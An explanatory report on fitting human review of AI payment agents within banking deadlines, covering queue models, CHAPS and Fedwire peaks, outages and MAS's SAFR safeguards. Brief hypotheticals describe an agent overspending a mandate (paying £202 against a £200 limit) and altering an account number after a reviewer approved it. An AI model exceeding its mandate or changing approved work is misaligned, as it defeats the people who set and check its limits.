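Besanson also simulated 1,000 purchase orders in each of 50 runs. When the company only audited orders afterwards, about 27 per run broke the rule requiring approval for large purchases. With the SARC design, none did, but the software sent about 160 orders per run to a person, who would need 16 hours to review them at six minutes each.

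The result of zero depends on the assumption that the software recognises and stops every large order. When Besanson assumed that it missed 10% of them and that enforcement failed in another 5% of cases, almost four orders per run got through. The simulation is also weak evidence about waiting, because its waiting-time curve comes from the Erlang C formula rather than from observations of reviewers. The simulation does show how a rule about which actions need approval creates work for reviewers, so a bank has to choose the rule and the number of reviewers together.

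### When faster drafts lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo show mathematically that an agent that prepares payments faster can lengthen the review queue if some of its mistakes get past the reviewer and come back as extra work.

In their example, a person takes an hour on average to do a task by hand, and the time varies little. With AI, the person spends 30 minutes checking a draft, but in 15% of cases misses an error that later takes an average of two hours and 20 minutes to fix. The mean time per task falls from 60 minutes to 51, but task times vary much more, with v₂ rising from 0.10 to 1.25.

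If 0.5 tasks arrive an hour, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it. The few tasks that go wrong occupy the team for so long that they delay the others by more than the AI saves. Above about 0.76 tasks an hour, the time saved outweighs the extra variation in how long tasks take, and waits are shorter with AI. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the mean wait is about five hours without AI and three with it.

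A bank's agent could create the same pattern. A reviewer might approve most repaired payments in a minute each, but missing a wrong account number can lead to complaints, requests to return the money and hours of investigation. Those cases delay the next day's approvals if the same team handles them. If another department does, the reviewers' figures look good even though the bank may have gained nothing overall.

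Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate when AI can help an overloaded team keep up with its work. Checking the AI's output and correcting any errors the check missed must take less time, on average, than doing the task by hand, and the team must use AI for enough of its tasks. With the same figures, a team that receives 10% more work than it can do by hand would have to use AI for at least 61% of that work.

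These results are proved for a simplified model of a team, which treats all reviewers as one pool and adds correction time to the original task, as if the error came back immediately. The numbers are illustrations, and the authors collected no workplace data. A bank would have to record all the staff time each payment takes, including corrections weeks later, to find out whether its agent shortens the queue. Rare errors affect the result most, and a short trial could easily miss them.

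### Less checking at the busiest time

If reviewers spent four minutes on each payment instead of five during the 15:00 peak, together they could check 90 an hour. The backlog would disappear, and only the six payments that arrived in the last four minutes would miss the cut-off. If they took six minutes, about 86 would miss it. Reviewers therefore have a strong reason to hurry, and nobody can tell from the approval record whether a check was careful.

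Bartolucci and Vivo argue that some hurrying is rational. In their model, a reviewer looks briefly at a draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if:

**Chance of an error > θ / (κK)**

K is the loss from an error that escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to everyone else in the queue, so it rises when the queue is long. When θ rises, the reviewer lets riskier drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the ones they do check.

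In one illustration, risky drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. The extra work lengthens the queue, so reviewers check less even though there are more errors to find. The chance of error above which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%, so a draft with a 20% chance of error is no longer checked. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, the time spent on checking falls from 46 minutes to 13.

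A larger possible loss, K, lowers the threshold, so under the model reviewers should still check a €500,000 payment to a new payee on a busy afternoon, even if the chance of an error is small. Hurrying is justified mainly for small payments and ones that the bank can recover. The model also assumes that errors occur by chance, but Bartolucci and Vivo warn that people who know the threshold can aim just below it. A fraudster who knew that reviewers rush before 17:40 could send a false invoice at 17:20.

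Some measured evidence suggests that people check less when they have less time. Naito cites research on US patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when promoted. After promotion, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. Examining a patent takes far longer than checking a payment, so a bank can't use this research to estimate how many errors its reviewers would miss in a four-minute check.

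### A limit on the work that enters review

Naito proposes protecting careful review by capping the hours reviewers spend on it in each period. Reviewers give each submission the time it needs, and unfinished work waits. Unusually long or numerous submissions must meet an extra requirement, such as waiting in person, before they can join the queue. Software measures their length and number without judging their quality.

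Naito proves that the cap keeps the reviewers' workload within the limit however much work arrives. The proof also shows that the backlog stays bounded only if the work admitted to the queue does not keep exceeding capacity. In the 15:00 peak, a cap would let the reviewers spend five minutes on every payment, but 54 payments would still miss the cut-off.

A patent office may be able to make an applicant wait outside the queue, but the legal period for a payment order in the EU or the UK would keep running during the wait. Naito accepts that cases with statutory deadlines need an exemption or a priority lane, and recommends selecting these cases by formal type instead of content. A payment's due date would fit this approach because software can read it without assessing the payment.

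The cap could still help a bank decide how much work to give its reviewers. Naito suggests comparing past workloads with error rates and setting the limit below the point where errors start to increase. The bank can then occasionally insert known errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Doing this would show whether six people can properly check 72 payments an hour or only approve them at that rate.

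Naito also proves that if work grows by a constant percentage each year and capacity grows only by a constant amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity. If the bank's normal load of 54 items an hour grew by 30% a year and it hired nobody, the six reviewers would reach 100% utilisation after about 13 months, even in a normal hour. Doubling the team would postpone this by only 2.6 years. The 30% is Naito's example and not a forecast for banks, but an agent that makes it cheaper to prepare payments could increase the number that need approval.

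Naito also ran 100,000 simulations with different assumptions about growth, staffing and how people would try to get around the limits. Limiting the number of submissions and charging for unusually heavy ones delayed overload by a median of three years, compared with only improving the reviewers' capacity. In most simulations, this advantage disappeared if people learned to avoid the charge within about six years. Naito chose the ranges for these assumptions rather than estimating them from a working system, so the three-year figure depends on those choices.

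## Payment peaks, backlogs and late settlement on record

In the example of the six reviewers, a backlog formed because arrivals rose by two-thirds, from 54 payments an hour to 90. CHAPS volumes can be that far above average for a whole day. On Tuesday 2 April 2024, CHAPS settled a record 344,099 payments, 66% more than that year's daily average of 207,609, according to the Bank of England's *Payment and settlement statistics*.

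Long-term growth is slow by comparison. The Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes* shows that the average number of CHAPS payments a day rose 55% between 2011 and 2025. A bank that hires reviewers to keep pace with its average volume can therefore still fall far behind on a single day.

### Holidays and month ends

CHAPS settled a record 342,604 payments on Thursday 28 March 2024, the last working day before the four-day Easter weekend. It broke that record on the next working day, 2 April, which was also the first working day of the month.

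Suppose a bank's workload rises and falls with CHAPS as a whole, and its reviewers are busy 75% of the time on an average day. On each of those two days, they would have had about 24% more work than they could do. They would have left about two hours of work unfinished on Thursday, and D+1 would have made those payments due on Tuesday, the busier day. After Tuesday, they would have needed almost two average days to catch up. To keep up on both days without overtime, they would have had to be busy no more than about 60% of the time on an average day.

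A single bank's peaks can differ from the national ones, and the statistics don't show how many payments a person had to approve. But the dates of the national peaks are easy to predict. The Bank of England forecasts CHAPS volumes to help banks decide on staffing, according to a summary on mjd.id.au of one of the Bank's blog posts.

The days with the highest payment value are not always the days with the most payments, so a bank should plan its staffing by the number of payments. CHAPS set its value record on Monday 3 October 2022, when it processed £642.7 billion, passing the record set on Friday 30 September, the last day of a quarter. A few very large payments between banks can produce such a record without giving reviewers much extra work. Payments between financial institutions make up 24% of CHAPS payments but 73% of the value, and the median CHAPS payment is £4,668. CHAPS carried about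 158,000 customer payments a day in 2025, according to the *Annual Summary of Payment Statistics 2025* (2026).

### Peaks within the day

Fedwire is busiest by value between 3:00 and 4:30 p.m. Eastern Time. *The Dueling Intraday Demands on Reserves* (2024), a Liberty Street Economics post by two researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also reports that more than half of the day's value settles in the last third of the operating day. Fedwire opens at 9:00 p.m. the evening before, so the last third starts at about 11:40 a.m. and covers most of the US working day.

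The afternoon peak ends more than two hours before Fedwire's customer cut-off, but only half an hour before Lead Bank's cut-off for same-day wires.

These figures are weak evidence about reviewers' workload because they measure the value of payments rather than their number. The Federal Reserve notes that payments between banks account for most of the value on Fedwire, although most payments are for customers. A bank that reviews customers' wires has to use its own records to find when they peak.

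In *Changes in the Timing Distribution of Fedwire Funds Transfers*, Armantier, Arnold and McAndrews already described the late peak as a long-standing pattern and warned that sending large payments late in the day can increase operational risk. The peak occurs partly because a bank with little money in its account at the Federal Reserve may wait for other banks to pay it before it pays them.

The timing of payments also shifts over the years. Between 2015 and 2019, the money that banks held at the Federal Reserve declined, and the time by which half of Fedwire's daily value had settled moved almost an hour later, according to Liberty Street Economics. Duffie (2026), in *The Payment System Puts a Floor on the Fed's Balance Sheet*, looks at when the ten bank groups most active in lending against US government debt had received half of their incoming money. The earliest and latest times between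 2015 and February 2026 were about 250 minutes apart, though most changes were smaller. A bank that sets its reviewers' shifts from last year's pattern could still have too few people at work when the peak comes.

Payments can also build up to a peak while nobody is processing them. T2, the euro area's system for large payments, settled about 102,000 payments a day between 7:00 and 8:00 a.m. in the third quarter of 2022. In 2023 it began settling payments at 2:30 a.m., and by the third quarter of 2024 the number settled between 7:00 and 8:00 had fallen to about 50,000 a day, according to the Bank of England's *Proposal to extend RT2 and CHAPS settlement hours (phase 1)* (2025).

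An agent that works overnight can create the same kind of peak for reviewers. If it prepares 20 payments an hour from 17:00 to 09:00, the six reviewers arrive to find 320 waiting. Checking them takes almost four and a half hours, even if no new payments come in.

### CHAPS rules on paying early

The Bank of England's *CHAPS Reference Manual* sets throughput targets: a bank should settle 50% of its daily payments by value by 12:00, 75% by 15:00 and 90% by 17:00. These targets discourage banks from waiting for each other to pay first. The Bank of England investigates a possible breach if one of the banks with the least leeway has settled less than 48% by noon.

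The targets apply to the average over a calendar month, so one slow review rarely matters. If a reviewer holds a payment worth 3% of the bank's daily total until after noon, the bank's noon figure falls by three percentage points that day, but its average over 21 working days falls by only 0.14 points. A bank that left all its largest payments for an afternoon review team would see its average fall much further.

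The targets give a bank little reason to review its customers' payments quickly. If a bank had CHAPS's overall mix of payments, those to other financial institutions would make up 73% of the value it sent. By sending those first, it could meet the noon target and nearly meet the 15:00 one, even if every house purchase payment were still waiting for a reviewer.

A broader rule, which also covers small payments, requires banks to settle payments as soon as reasonably practicable, "subject to passing [their] relevant internal verification checking". Human approval of an agent's work could plausibly count as such a check, but it is harder to argue that a payment is being checked while it waits unopened in a queue.

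The manual also requires each bank to have capacity for unexpected volumes, set at twice the average of its peak days in the previous year. The rule does not specify whether capacity includes staff, but a bank that requires human approval for every payment can send only as many as its reviewers approve. If such a bank averaged 500 payments on its peak days, it would need capacity for 1,000. Six reviewers can check 576 in eight hours, so the bank would need 11 reviewers or a way to send some payments without approval.

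Fedwire has no throughput targets, according to Duffie. It charges banks an extra $0.26 for each payment they submit after 5:00 p.m., which is too little to give them much reason to submit earlier.

### When CHAPS stopped working

On 18 July 2024, CHAPS settled no payments from 10:57 to 15:02 because of a fault at Swift, whose network carries payment messages between banks. Bloomberg (2024) reported that Swift called it an "operational incident" unrelated to any cyberattack. The fault also affected other countries, and the European Central Bank kept its payment systems open later, according to Central Banking's *BoE’s high-value payment system hit by ‘global payments issue’*.

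The Bank of England confirmed that day in *CHAPS payments issue* (2024) that the fault was delaying some house purchases, but gave no number. If an average day's payments had been spread evenly over CHAPS's 12 hours, about 70,000 would have settled in those 245 minutes.

The Bank of England extended the settlement day by about 90 minutes, and every payment that banks had submitted settled before it ended. This met the official standard for critical payments, which is completion "by end of the value date" (the day the payment is due), according to the Bank's *A brief introduction to the Real-Time Gross Settlement system and CHAPS*. Settlement later in the day could still mean a delay for home buyers who had expected to collect their keys at lunchtime.

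Today's Conveyancer's *CHAPS payments issue restored says BofE* called this the third reported problem with CHAPS since 2014. The Bank of England's own log contains many more, including six in 2024 alone, though some lasted only minutes. These are four of the more serious ones:

| Date | Cause | Effect on CHAPS | Extension that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2023 | Technical fault before opening | Opened at 12:20 instead of 06:00 | None recorded |
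| 18 July 2024 | Fault at Swift | Stopped from 10:57 to 15:02 | About 90 minutes |
| 31 July 2024 | Expired certificate in the Bank of England's IT systems | Stopped from 16:39 to 18:10 | About an hour |
| 30 September 2024 | Extra logging that staff had not removed | Slow from 06:00 to 08:43, then stopped for ten minutes | None recorded |

None of these incidents came from a backlog of human work or involved the review of an AI agent's action. The log would be unlikely to show such a case, because it covers the central system and its connections. A payment that a reviewer approved too late would not count as an outage, and it would not contradict the statement that all submitted payments settled, because the bank had never submitted it.

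The incident of 30 September 2024 is the closest parallel to a slow review. After CHAPS closed on the previous Friday, staff added software that recorded extra information. Because of a flawed procedure, it was still running when CHAPS opened on Monday 30 September, the last day of the quarter, and it slowed settlement for more than two and a half hours. The incident shows that a precaution can delay payments even when nothing has failed, but it provides no evidence about how quickly people work.

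People also take much longer than software to clear a backlog. After the July fault, CHAPS settled several hours of delayed payments by the end of the day. Suppose the six reviewers' payment approval screen fails for 245 minutes while 54 items an hour keep arriving. About 220 items are waiting when it works again. The team can handle only 18 items an hour beyond the new arrivals, so it needs more than 12 working hours to clear the backlog.

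### Asking for more time

An outage affects every bank at once, which gives the Bank of England a strong reason to keep CHAPS open. A bank with a review backlog, by contrast, has to ask for an extension. Under the Bank of England's manual, a direct participant can ask by 17:30 if it cannot send all the customer payments it has accepted for that day. This rule sets no minimum value, whereas Fedwire requires more than $3 billion of unsent payments.

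The wording doesn't rule out an extension for a shortage of reviewers, and the Bank of England must not unreasonably refuse one. But all the other direct participants must support the extension, and under the manual, banks should minimise the need for one. In the earlier example of the 15:00 peak, the reviewers would have finished the 54 late payments at 18:25. The bank would have been asking more than 30 other participants to stay open an extra 45 minutes because it had too few reviewers.

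The bank must also warn the Bank of England as soon as it has reasonable grounds to believe it cannot send everything on time. In that example, it would have had those grounds soon after 15:00. A bank that waited until 17:25 to give this warning would have broken the rule even if it then got its extension.

Compensation for delays can be small. In 2014, an outage at the Bank of England delayed tens of thousands of payments. Only 36 people complained to the Bank, and it paid nine of them a total of £4,056.89, an average of about £451, according to Bloomberg. These figures probably understate the harm, because people who lost money may have complained to their own bank or solicitor, or not complained at all.

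### How one delay causes others

Suppose three house purchases are due to complete on the same afternoon, and the second and third each depend on money from the one before. Each bank takes an hour to process, review and send a payment, and each solicitor takes 15 minutes to order the next one. The last column shows what happens if a review queue at the first bank adds 45 minutes.

| Payment | Ordered | Sent | Sent after a 45-minute delay at the first bank |
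|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13:30 | 14:30 | 15:15 |
| Second | 14:45 | 15:45 | 16:30 |
| Third | 16:00 | 17:00 | 17:45 |

The third payment now misses the 17:40 cut-off. The last seller goes unpaid and the last buyer probably cannot move in, although neither is a customer of the bank that caused the delay. That bank sent its own payment almost two and a half hours before the cut-off, so its records show no problem.

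A late payment also disrupts the receiving bank's plans for its own money. Suppose Bank B expects £200 million from Bank A at 14:00 and plans to use £150 million of it for payments at 15:00. If a reviewer at Bank A has not approved the payment by 15:00, Bank B has to use other money, borrow or make its own customers wait.

Large US banks often wait for incoming payments before sending their own. Duffie describes research which found that, among the largest users of Fedwire, the amount a bank has received in the past 15 minutes helps predict how much it sends in the next minute. The link is stronger when banks hold less money at the Federal Reserve. If enough banks wait for each other, payments can almost stop, which is known as gridlock.

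On 17 September 2019, the ten bank groups in Duffie's analysis received their money later than on any other day between 2015 and early 2026. That day, the interest rate on overnight loans secured by US government debt rose to 3.15 percentage points above the rate the Federal Reserve pays banks. Banks' balances at the Federal Reserve had fallen to their lowest level of the period, so the main problem was a shortage of money rather than slow checking.

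A queue of $18,000 wires would not have such an effect, but holding several billion-dollar payments for approval might add to the strain, particularly at the end of a quarter. Banks' total balances at the Federal Reserve fell by about $100 billion at the end of both the third and fourth quarters of 2025 and recovered the next day.

When a bank marks a payment as non-urgent, CHAPS tries to settle it together with payments coming the other way, which reduces the amount of money banks need. This takes about eight minutes on average. The system cannot match a payment that a reviewer has not yet released, so slow approval at one bank can make matching less effective for others. Matching also adds processing time after the review, so a bank should probably mark a house payment as urgent if it is already running late.

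One bank's shortage of money can hold up settlement for others. On 8 September 2021, a participant in Faster Payments had too little money in its settlement account, and the first settlement of the day was 45 minutes late. The Bank of England does not explain the shortage. Customers may not have noticed, because UK banks usually credit instant payments before they settle with each other.

### The next day's queue

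Payments that miss the cut-off unchecked also take up reviewers' time the next day. Suppose the 54 late payments from the 15:00 peak are still unchecked at 09:00 the next morning. If new items arrive at the normal rate of 54 an hour, the team clears 18 of the backlog an hour and catches up by noon. If 66 arrive an hour, it clears only six of the backlog an hour and is still behind when that afternoon's peak starts.

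The reviewers can prevent this by staying until 18:25 on the first evening. The bank can then send the approved payments when CHAPS opens at 06:00, and the team starts the day without a backlog. Before sending them, the bank should check that its customers still want to pay, because a purchase may have fallen through overnight.

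## Ways to fit human review inside the deadline

In the example of the 15:00 peak, six reviewers could check 186 of the 240 payments that arrived before the CHAPS cut-off at 17:40, so 54 were late. A bank can reduce the number of late payments by changing when payments arrive, how many people check them or which payments a person sees. The table shows the effect of each change on the same afternoon, assuming 90 payments an hour, five-minute checks, instant sending and no random variation in arrivals.

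| Change | Payments that miss 17:40 | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 54 | Nothing |
| Same-day cut-off moves to 17:04 | None of those it accepts | 54 customers have to wait until the next day |
| Half the payments can wait, so the urgent half goes first | 4 | About 50 ordinary transfers wait until morning |
| Two more reviewers start at 15:00 | 7 or 8 | 5 hours 20 minutes of staff time |
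| Reviewers check a third of the payments as drafts in the morning | 5 | Customers have to prepare those payments earlier |
| A standing limit releases half without review | 4 | Nobody checks 120 payments |
| Software releases 95% and sends 5% to reviewers | Fewer than 1 | Nobody checks 228 payments |
| Reviewers check a sample after execution | None | Reviewers cannot stop any payment |

### Changing the cut-off or the order of the queue

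An earlier cut-off lets the bank tell 54 customers before they order that their money will move the next day, so a house buyer can arrange a later completion. It gets more payments out the same day only if customers respond by ordering before 15:00, when the reviewers have spare time. If they all order between 15:00 and 17:04, the reviewers receive the same 240 payments in less time and 54 are still late.

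EU and UK banks must keep the legal cut-off near the end of the business day, but they can limit their promise of same-day payment to orders that arrive earlier.

Reviewing the payments with the nearest deadline first costs little more than the software to sort the queue. But it can make more payments miss their deadlines when the queue is already too long. Suppose one reviewer at a US bank has 12 tax payments due at Fedwire by 5:00 p.m. and 20 wires due by 6:45 p.m. It is 4:50 p.m. and each check takes five minutes. The reviewer finishes two tax payments in time. If the software keeps the other ten at the top because their deadline was earliest, reviewing them takes the next 50 minutes, and nine of the wires miss their cut-off too. If the software moves the ten late payments to the next day's queue at 5:00 p.m., the reviewer can finish all 20 wires.

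### Adding reviewers at the peak

Extra reviewers help most if they start before the backlog forms. With two more people, the team in the example can check 96 payments an hour, slightly more than the number that arrive.

| Two extra reviewers start at | Payments that miss 17:40 |
|---|---|
| 15:00 | 7 or 8 |
| 16:00 | 16 |
| 17:00 | 40 |
| Never | 54 |

If their time costs £40 an hour, starting at 15:00 costs about £213 and saves about 46 payments, or about £4.60 per payment. That is cheap, but the bank needs people who already have the training and access rights to approve payments, and it has to call them as soon as arrivals rise. On a national peak day such as 2 April 2024, the teams that would lend staff may be just as busy.

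### Reviewing before the customer submits the order

Reviewers can check drafts during quiet hours without using any of the time the law allows for a payment. From 09:00 to 15:00, the six reviewers can check 108 more items than they receive, enough for a third of the afternoon's payments.

The software should record the approved payee, account number, amount and date, compare them with the payment just before sending it, and cancel the approval if anything differs. Otherwise an agent could change the account number after the reviewer approved the payment.

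A bank can also review payees in advance. A company that pays 200 suppliers every week makes about 870 payments a month. If ten suppliers change their bank details that month, checking each change takes ten decisions instead of 870, and none has to be made on the afternoon of a payment. This catches money going to the wrong account, but not a wrong amount, a duplicate or a false invoice from a genuine supplier.

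Early review cannot help when the agent's work starts only after the order arrives, as with a repair to a faulty payment.

### Approving a batch or setting a standing limit

When a reviewer approves a payroll as a single batch, one decision covers hundreds of payments. The reviewer can see from the total that the agent has doubled everyone's wages, but probably not that it has swapped two employees' account numbers.

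With a standing limit, a person decides in advance how much the agent may pay without individual approval, and software enforces the limit. At a bank with a typical mix of CHAPS payments, a limit of £5,000 would let the agent send about half of them on its own. If the bank also sets a daily total of £500,000, a faulty agent could still make 100 wrong payments of £5,000 before the software stops it, so the daily total determines the largest possible loss. A much lower total for new payees would reduce that loss while delaying few ordinary payments.

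The agent must not be able to change or interpret the limit. Davidovic and Tourpe propose separating payment systems into three layers. In the first, the AI works out what to pay and when. The second checks authorisation with fixed rules that always give the same answer for the same payment, and the third settles the payment. People still use judgement, but earlier, when they write the rules. Davidovic and Tourpe present the layers as a design principle, not as a description of how most payment systems work.

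Participants in Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) thought a well-defined mandate would settle many later questions about liability when an agent pays on a customer's behalf, but doubted that agents would always stay within one. In their example, a customer allows the agent to spend up to £200 and it finds the product for £202. Separate software that rejects any payment above £200 would stop that purchase, whereas a limit written only in the agent's instructions might not.

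### Automatic checks, with people for the exceptions

On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), a detailed design for automatic checks at "runtime", the moment when an AI agent tries to act. MAS developed SAFR with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa. According to Fintech News Singapore, the agents' actions may include payments, trading orders and credit approvals.

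Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of the design, which work roughly as follows:

1. The agent submits a structured record of what it intends to do, why, and on what evidence.
2. Software checks the agent's identity against a register.
3. It retrieves the rules that apply, such as the bank's policies, legal requirements and the customer's mandate.
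4. It compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
5. It adds the decision to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, the software can deny the action, execute it automatically, execute it but flag it for review ("observe"), or pause it until a person approves ("escalate"). Only escalation makes a payment wait for review, so only escalated payments take reviewers' time before the deadline.

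A bank might save review time and still stop about as many errors if people check only the payments that software escalates. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments, of which 20 are wrong, and the software escalates 500, including 18 of the wrong ones. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors they see would stop about 14 if they checked only the escalated payments and 16 if they checked all 10,000. Checking all of them would take 833 hours at five minutes each. Checking only the 500 would take 125 hours, even at 15 minutes each, and if the extra time raised the detection rate to 90%, reviewers would also stop about 16.

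AI can also shorten the remaining checks. On the panel that Nacha reported, Chetan Cariappa of the software company Intellect Design Arena recommended using AI to gather evidence on a problem payment and suggest a correction. Reviewers then don't have to look for the invoice and payment history, but they may check less closely if the suggestion is convincing.

The arrangement fails when the automatic checks miss the errors that matter. A payment can have a valid account number, fall within every limit and still go to the wrong supplier. If the bank uses the same language model to prepare a payment and to check it, the model may misread the invoice the same way twice. The arrangement can also fail when many exceptions arrive at once. If a fault in the agent garbles every payee's name, the software may escalate all 90 payments an hour, leaving reviewers with the same queue as before.

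### Checking a sample after execution

Sampling finds repeated mistakes better than single ones. Suppose reviewers check a random 5% of payments after execution and catch 80% of the errors in that sample. If a fault makes the agent get 2% of its payments wrong, the chance that any one payment reveals the fault is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.08%. On average, the agent makes 1,250 payments, 25 of them wrong, before a reviewer finds the first error. At 90 payments an hour, that takes almost 14 hours.

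A 20% sample would cut the average to about three and a half hours and six wrong payments. The team would have to do 18 checks an hour, a quarter of its capacity.

The bank should choose part of the sample by risk, such as payments to accounts the agent has changed, and part at random, to find unexpected faults. It has to check the sample while it can still recover the money. Checking a sample by mid-afternoon leaves time for same-day reversals if the ACH batch settles at 1:00 p.m., but a check even ten minutes after an irrevocable payment to a thief may be too late.

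### When time runs out

Whichever method a bank chooses, some payments will still be waiting at the end of the review window. None of SAFR's four outcomes covers an escalated payment that nobody opens. The bank can release it unreviewed, reject it or move it to a later window. The bank should decide in advance which of these to do for each type of action.

| Still waiting for a reviewer | What should happen | Reason |
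|---|---|---|
| CHAPS or Fedwire payment at the day's cut-off | Move to the next day and tell the customer | The bank may never recover a wrong payment |
| Same-day ACH payroll | Release entries that match last month's and hold the rest | The bank can reverse many mistakes, and employees need their wages |
| UK or EU transfer at the end of D+1, with no sign of error | Release | The law gives no more time, and a backlog is not a ground for refusal |
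| The same transfer, if the agent changed the account number | Hold, and phone the customer at once | A payment to a stranger usually costs far more than a late one |
| Provisional credit due that day | Release | A missing credit harms the customer and exposes the bank to damages |
| Rejection of a disputed transfer | Hold, and give provisional credit if US law allows more time | A hasty rejection can break the duty to investigate |

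Holding the transfer with the changed account number breaks the D+1 rule, so a bank should do it only in an emergency. A bank that has to do this every payday needs more reviewers or needs to send fewer payments to review.

If nobody has opened a US credit application after perhaps 20 days, the bank should warn a manager while a reviewer still has time to read the file before the 30-day deadline. No automatic decision is suitable at the deadline, because software would either send the agent's draft refusal without a person checking it or approve a loan that the applicant may not be able to repay.

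The software should apply the fallback when the review window ends, before the deadline. For the house payment that reached its reviewer at 16:50, the review window ended at 17:30. A first warning by 17:05 would have been more useful, because the bank could still have corrected a mistake and paid the same day.

Rejection by default mainly suits actions that the agent can simply try again, as with Besanson's purchase orders.

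### Is the review worth the delay?

A simple test compares the loss that a review prevents with the cost of waiting for it:

**Value of review = chance of an error × share of errors the reviewer catches × loss × share of the loss the bank cannot recover**

Suppose 0.2% of an agent's payments are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each wrong payment loses £20,000 before any recovery. If the bank can recover nothing, reviewing a payment saves an average of £32 (0.002 × 0.8 × £20,000). If the bank can usually recover 80% of the money, the review saves only 20% of that amount, or £6.40.

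If the delay costs £15, the bank should review the first payment before sending it and check the second afterwards. If none of the money can be recovered, review is worth £15 once the potential loss reaches £9,375. If 80% can be recovered, the potential loss before any recovery has to reach £46,875. A bank that sets one approval threshold for both wires and ACH payments will therefore review too few wires or too many ACH payments.

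The chance of an error matters just as much. If the agent has changed the account number and 2% of such changes are wrong, the value of review rises to £320 if none of the money can be recovered and £64 if 80% can, both well above £15.

The cost of delay also depends on the time of day. A five-minute check by an available reviewer may do no harm at 09:00, but at 17:33 it can make a house buyer miss the completion date. A bank should estimate the cost of delay separately for each hour and payment type, then add the cost of the reviewer's time, which is about £3.30 for five minutes at £40 an hour.

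The test uses averages, which can obscure a rare but very large loss. Suppose the agent also has a one in 10,000 chance of adding two zeros and sending £2 million instead of £20,000. Even if 80% of the money is recoverable, that possibility raises the value of review by about £32, from £6.40 to £38. A software limit on each payment would stop that mistake more cheaply than a person could.

Legal duties don't fit the calculation either. A bank cannot choose to miss the D+1 deadline because the review is worth £32 and a day's interest costs less. It also cannot reject disputed transfers without investigating them just because most are small. The calculation includes only the bank's losses, while a customer who loses a house may recover little from the bank. It also treats errors as separate events, so it puts far too low a value on a review that finds a fault that would have affected the next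 25 payments.

### How many errors does a busy reviewer catch?

These examples assume that reviewers catch 80% of errors, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. For the £20,000 payment with nothing recoverable, a reviewer has to catch at least 37.5% of errors to justify a delay that costs £15. If hurried reviewers catch only 30%, the value of review falls from £32 to £12, and the bank would do better to send the payment without review.

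Naito cites research on US patent examiners that suggests time pressure makes checking worse, but this research doesn't show whether a payment reviewer's detection rate would fall to 70% or to 30%.

Ordinary records won't quickly show whether reviewers are missing errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, a reviewer who checks 12 payments an hour sees a wrong payment about every 42 hours, or roughly once a working week. It is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare, and the bank may not learn of a missed error until a customer complains.

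A bank can measure how often reviewers catch errors faster by planting payments with deliberate errors among the real ones, using software to block any planted payment that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, the true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. The bank should test quiet and busy hours separately. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 in the morning but 60 of 100 after 16:00, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only ten planted payments in each period, catching eight in the morning and six after 16:00 would be very weak evidence of a difference.

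Checking 200 planted errors takes reviewers almost 17 hours, and they may learn to recognise artificial ones. But that is little time compared with what they would spend in a year on approvals that may catch few errors.

### What supervisors ask for

MAS has gone into the most technical detail, but SAFR does not bind banks. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not indicate what future guidance will require. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, a legal commentary, still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR, noting that MAS's earlier AI frameworks also began as voluntary work with industry and now shape its discussions with the firms it supervises.

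MAS's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, issued on 7 October 2026, carry more weight. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, and MAS confirmed in August that they would cover agents. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that boards and senior managers must oversee AI risks and make clear who is accountable for them. Institutions should meet some of the expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028. MAS will consult them in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance.

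MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, argued in a speech on 19 November 2026 that agents with more freedom and greater impact need stronger controls (Goh, 2026, *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*). MAS plans trials in which a company's agent monitors its cash and moves money when payments fall due. The company would set the agent's mandate, and its bank would decide the terms for accepting each instruction. This would allow human approval without requiring it for every payment.

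Supervisors elsewhere have been less specific. Nikhil Rathi, head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), argued in June 2026 that traditional rule-making would not work in some areas of AI and that the regulator would have to rely more on judgement. Clifford Chance reports that the Treasury has signalled that new payments regulation will address agents, and that FCA guidance is also expected. According to PYMNTS, the EU's supervisory authorities have asked only for "enhanced governance" of the most advanced models in finance, and Hong Kong relies on voluntary frameworks.

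In the United States, suppliers are building controls for AI agents before bank supervisors have defined them. Fiserv, which provides software to banks, launched a system called agentOS in May 2026 that includes human approval steps, audit trails and a switch to stop an agent. Two institutions were testing it by August.

### Should a person approve every payment?

Some payment specialists, including Sahota and Cariappa on Nacha's panel, want a person to keep making the decision for now. Cariappa warned that a bank cannot win back trust once it has damaged its reputation. This concern is hard to express in the value-of-review test, because news coverage of one misdirected payroll may cost a bank far more than the payroll amount.

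Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), wants banks to restrict agents' control over clients' money. "Why would we grant an AI agent looser boundaries than a seasoned portfolio manager?" he asked, as quoted in *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (Tan, 2026). The comparison does not necessarily support human approval of every action, because portfolio managers usually trade within limits without a colleague approving each trade.

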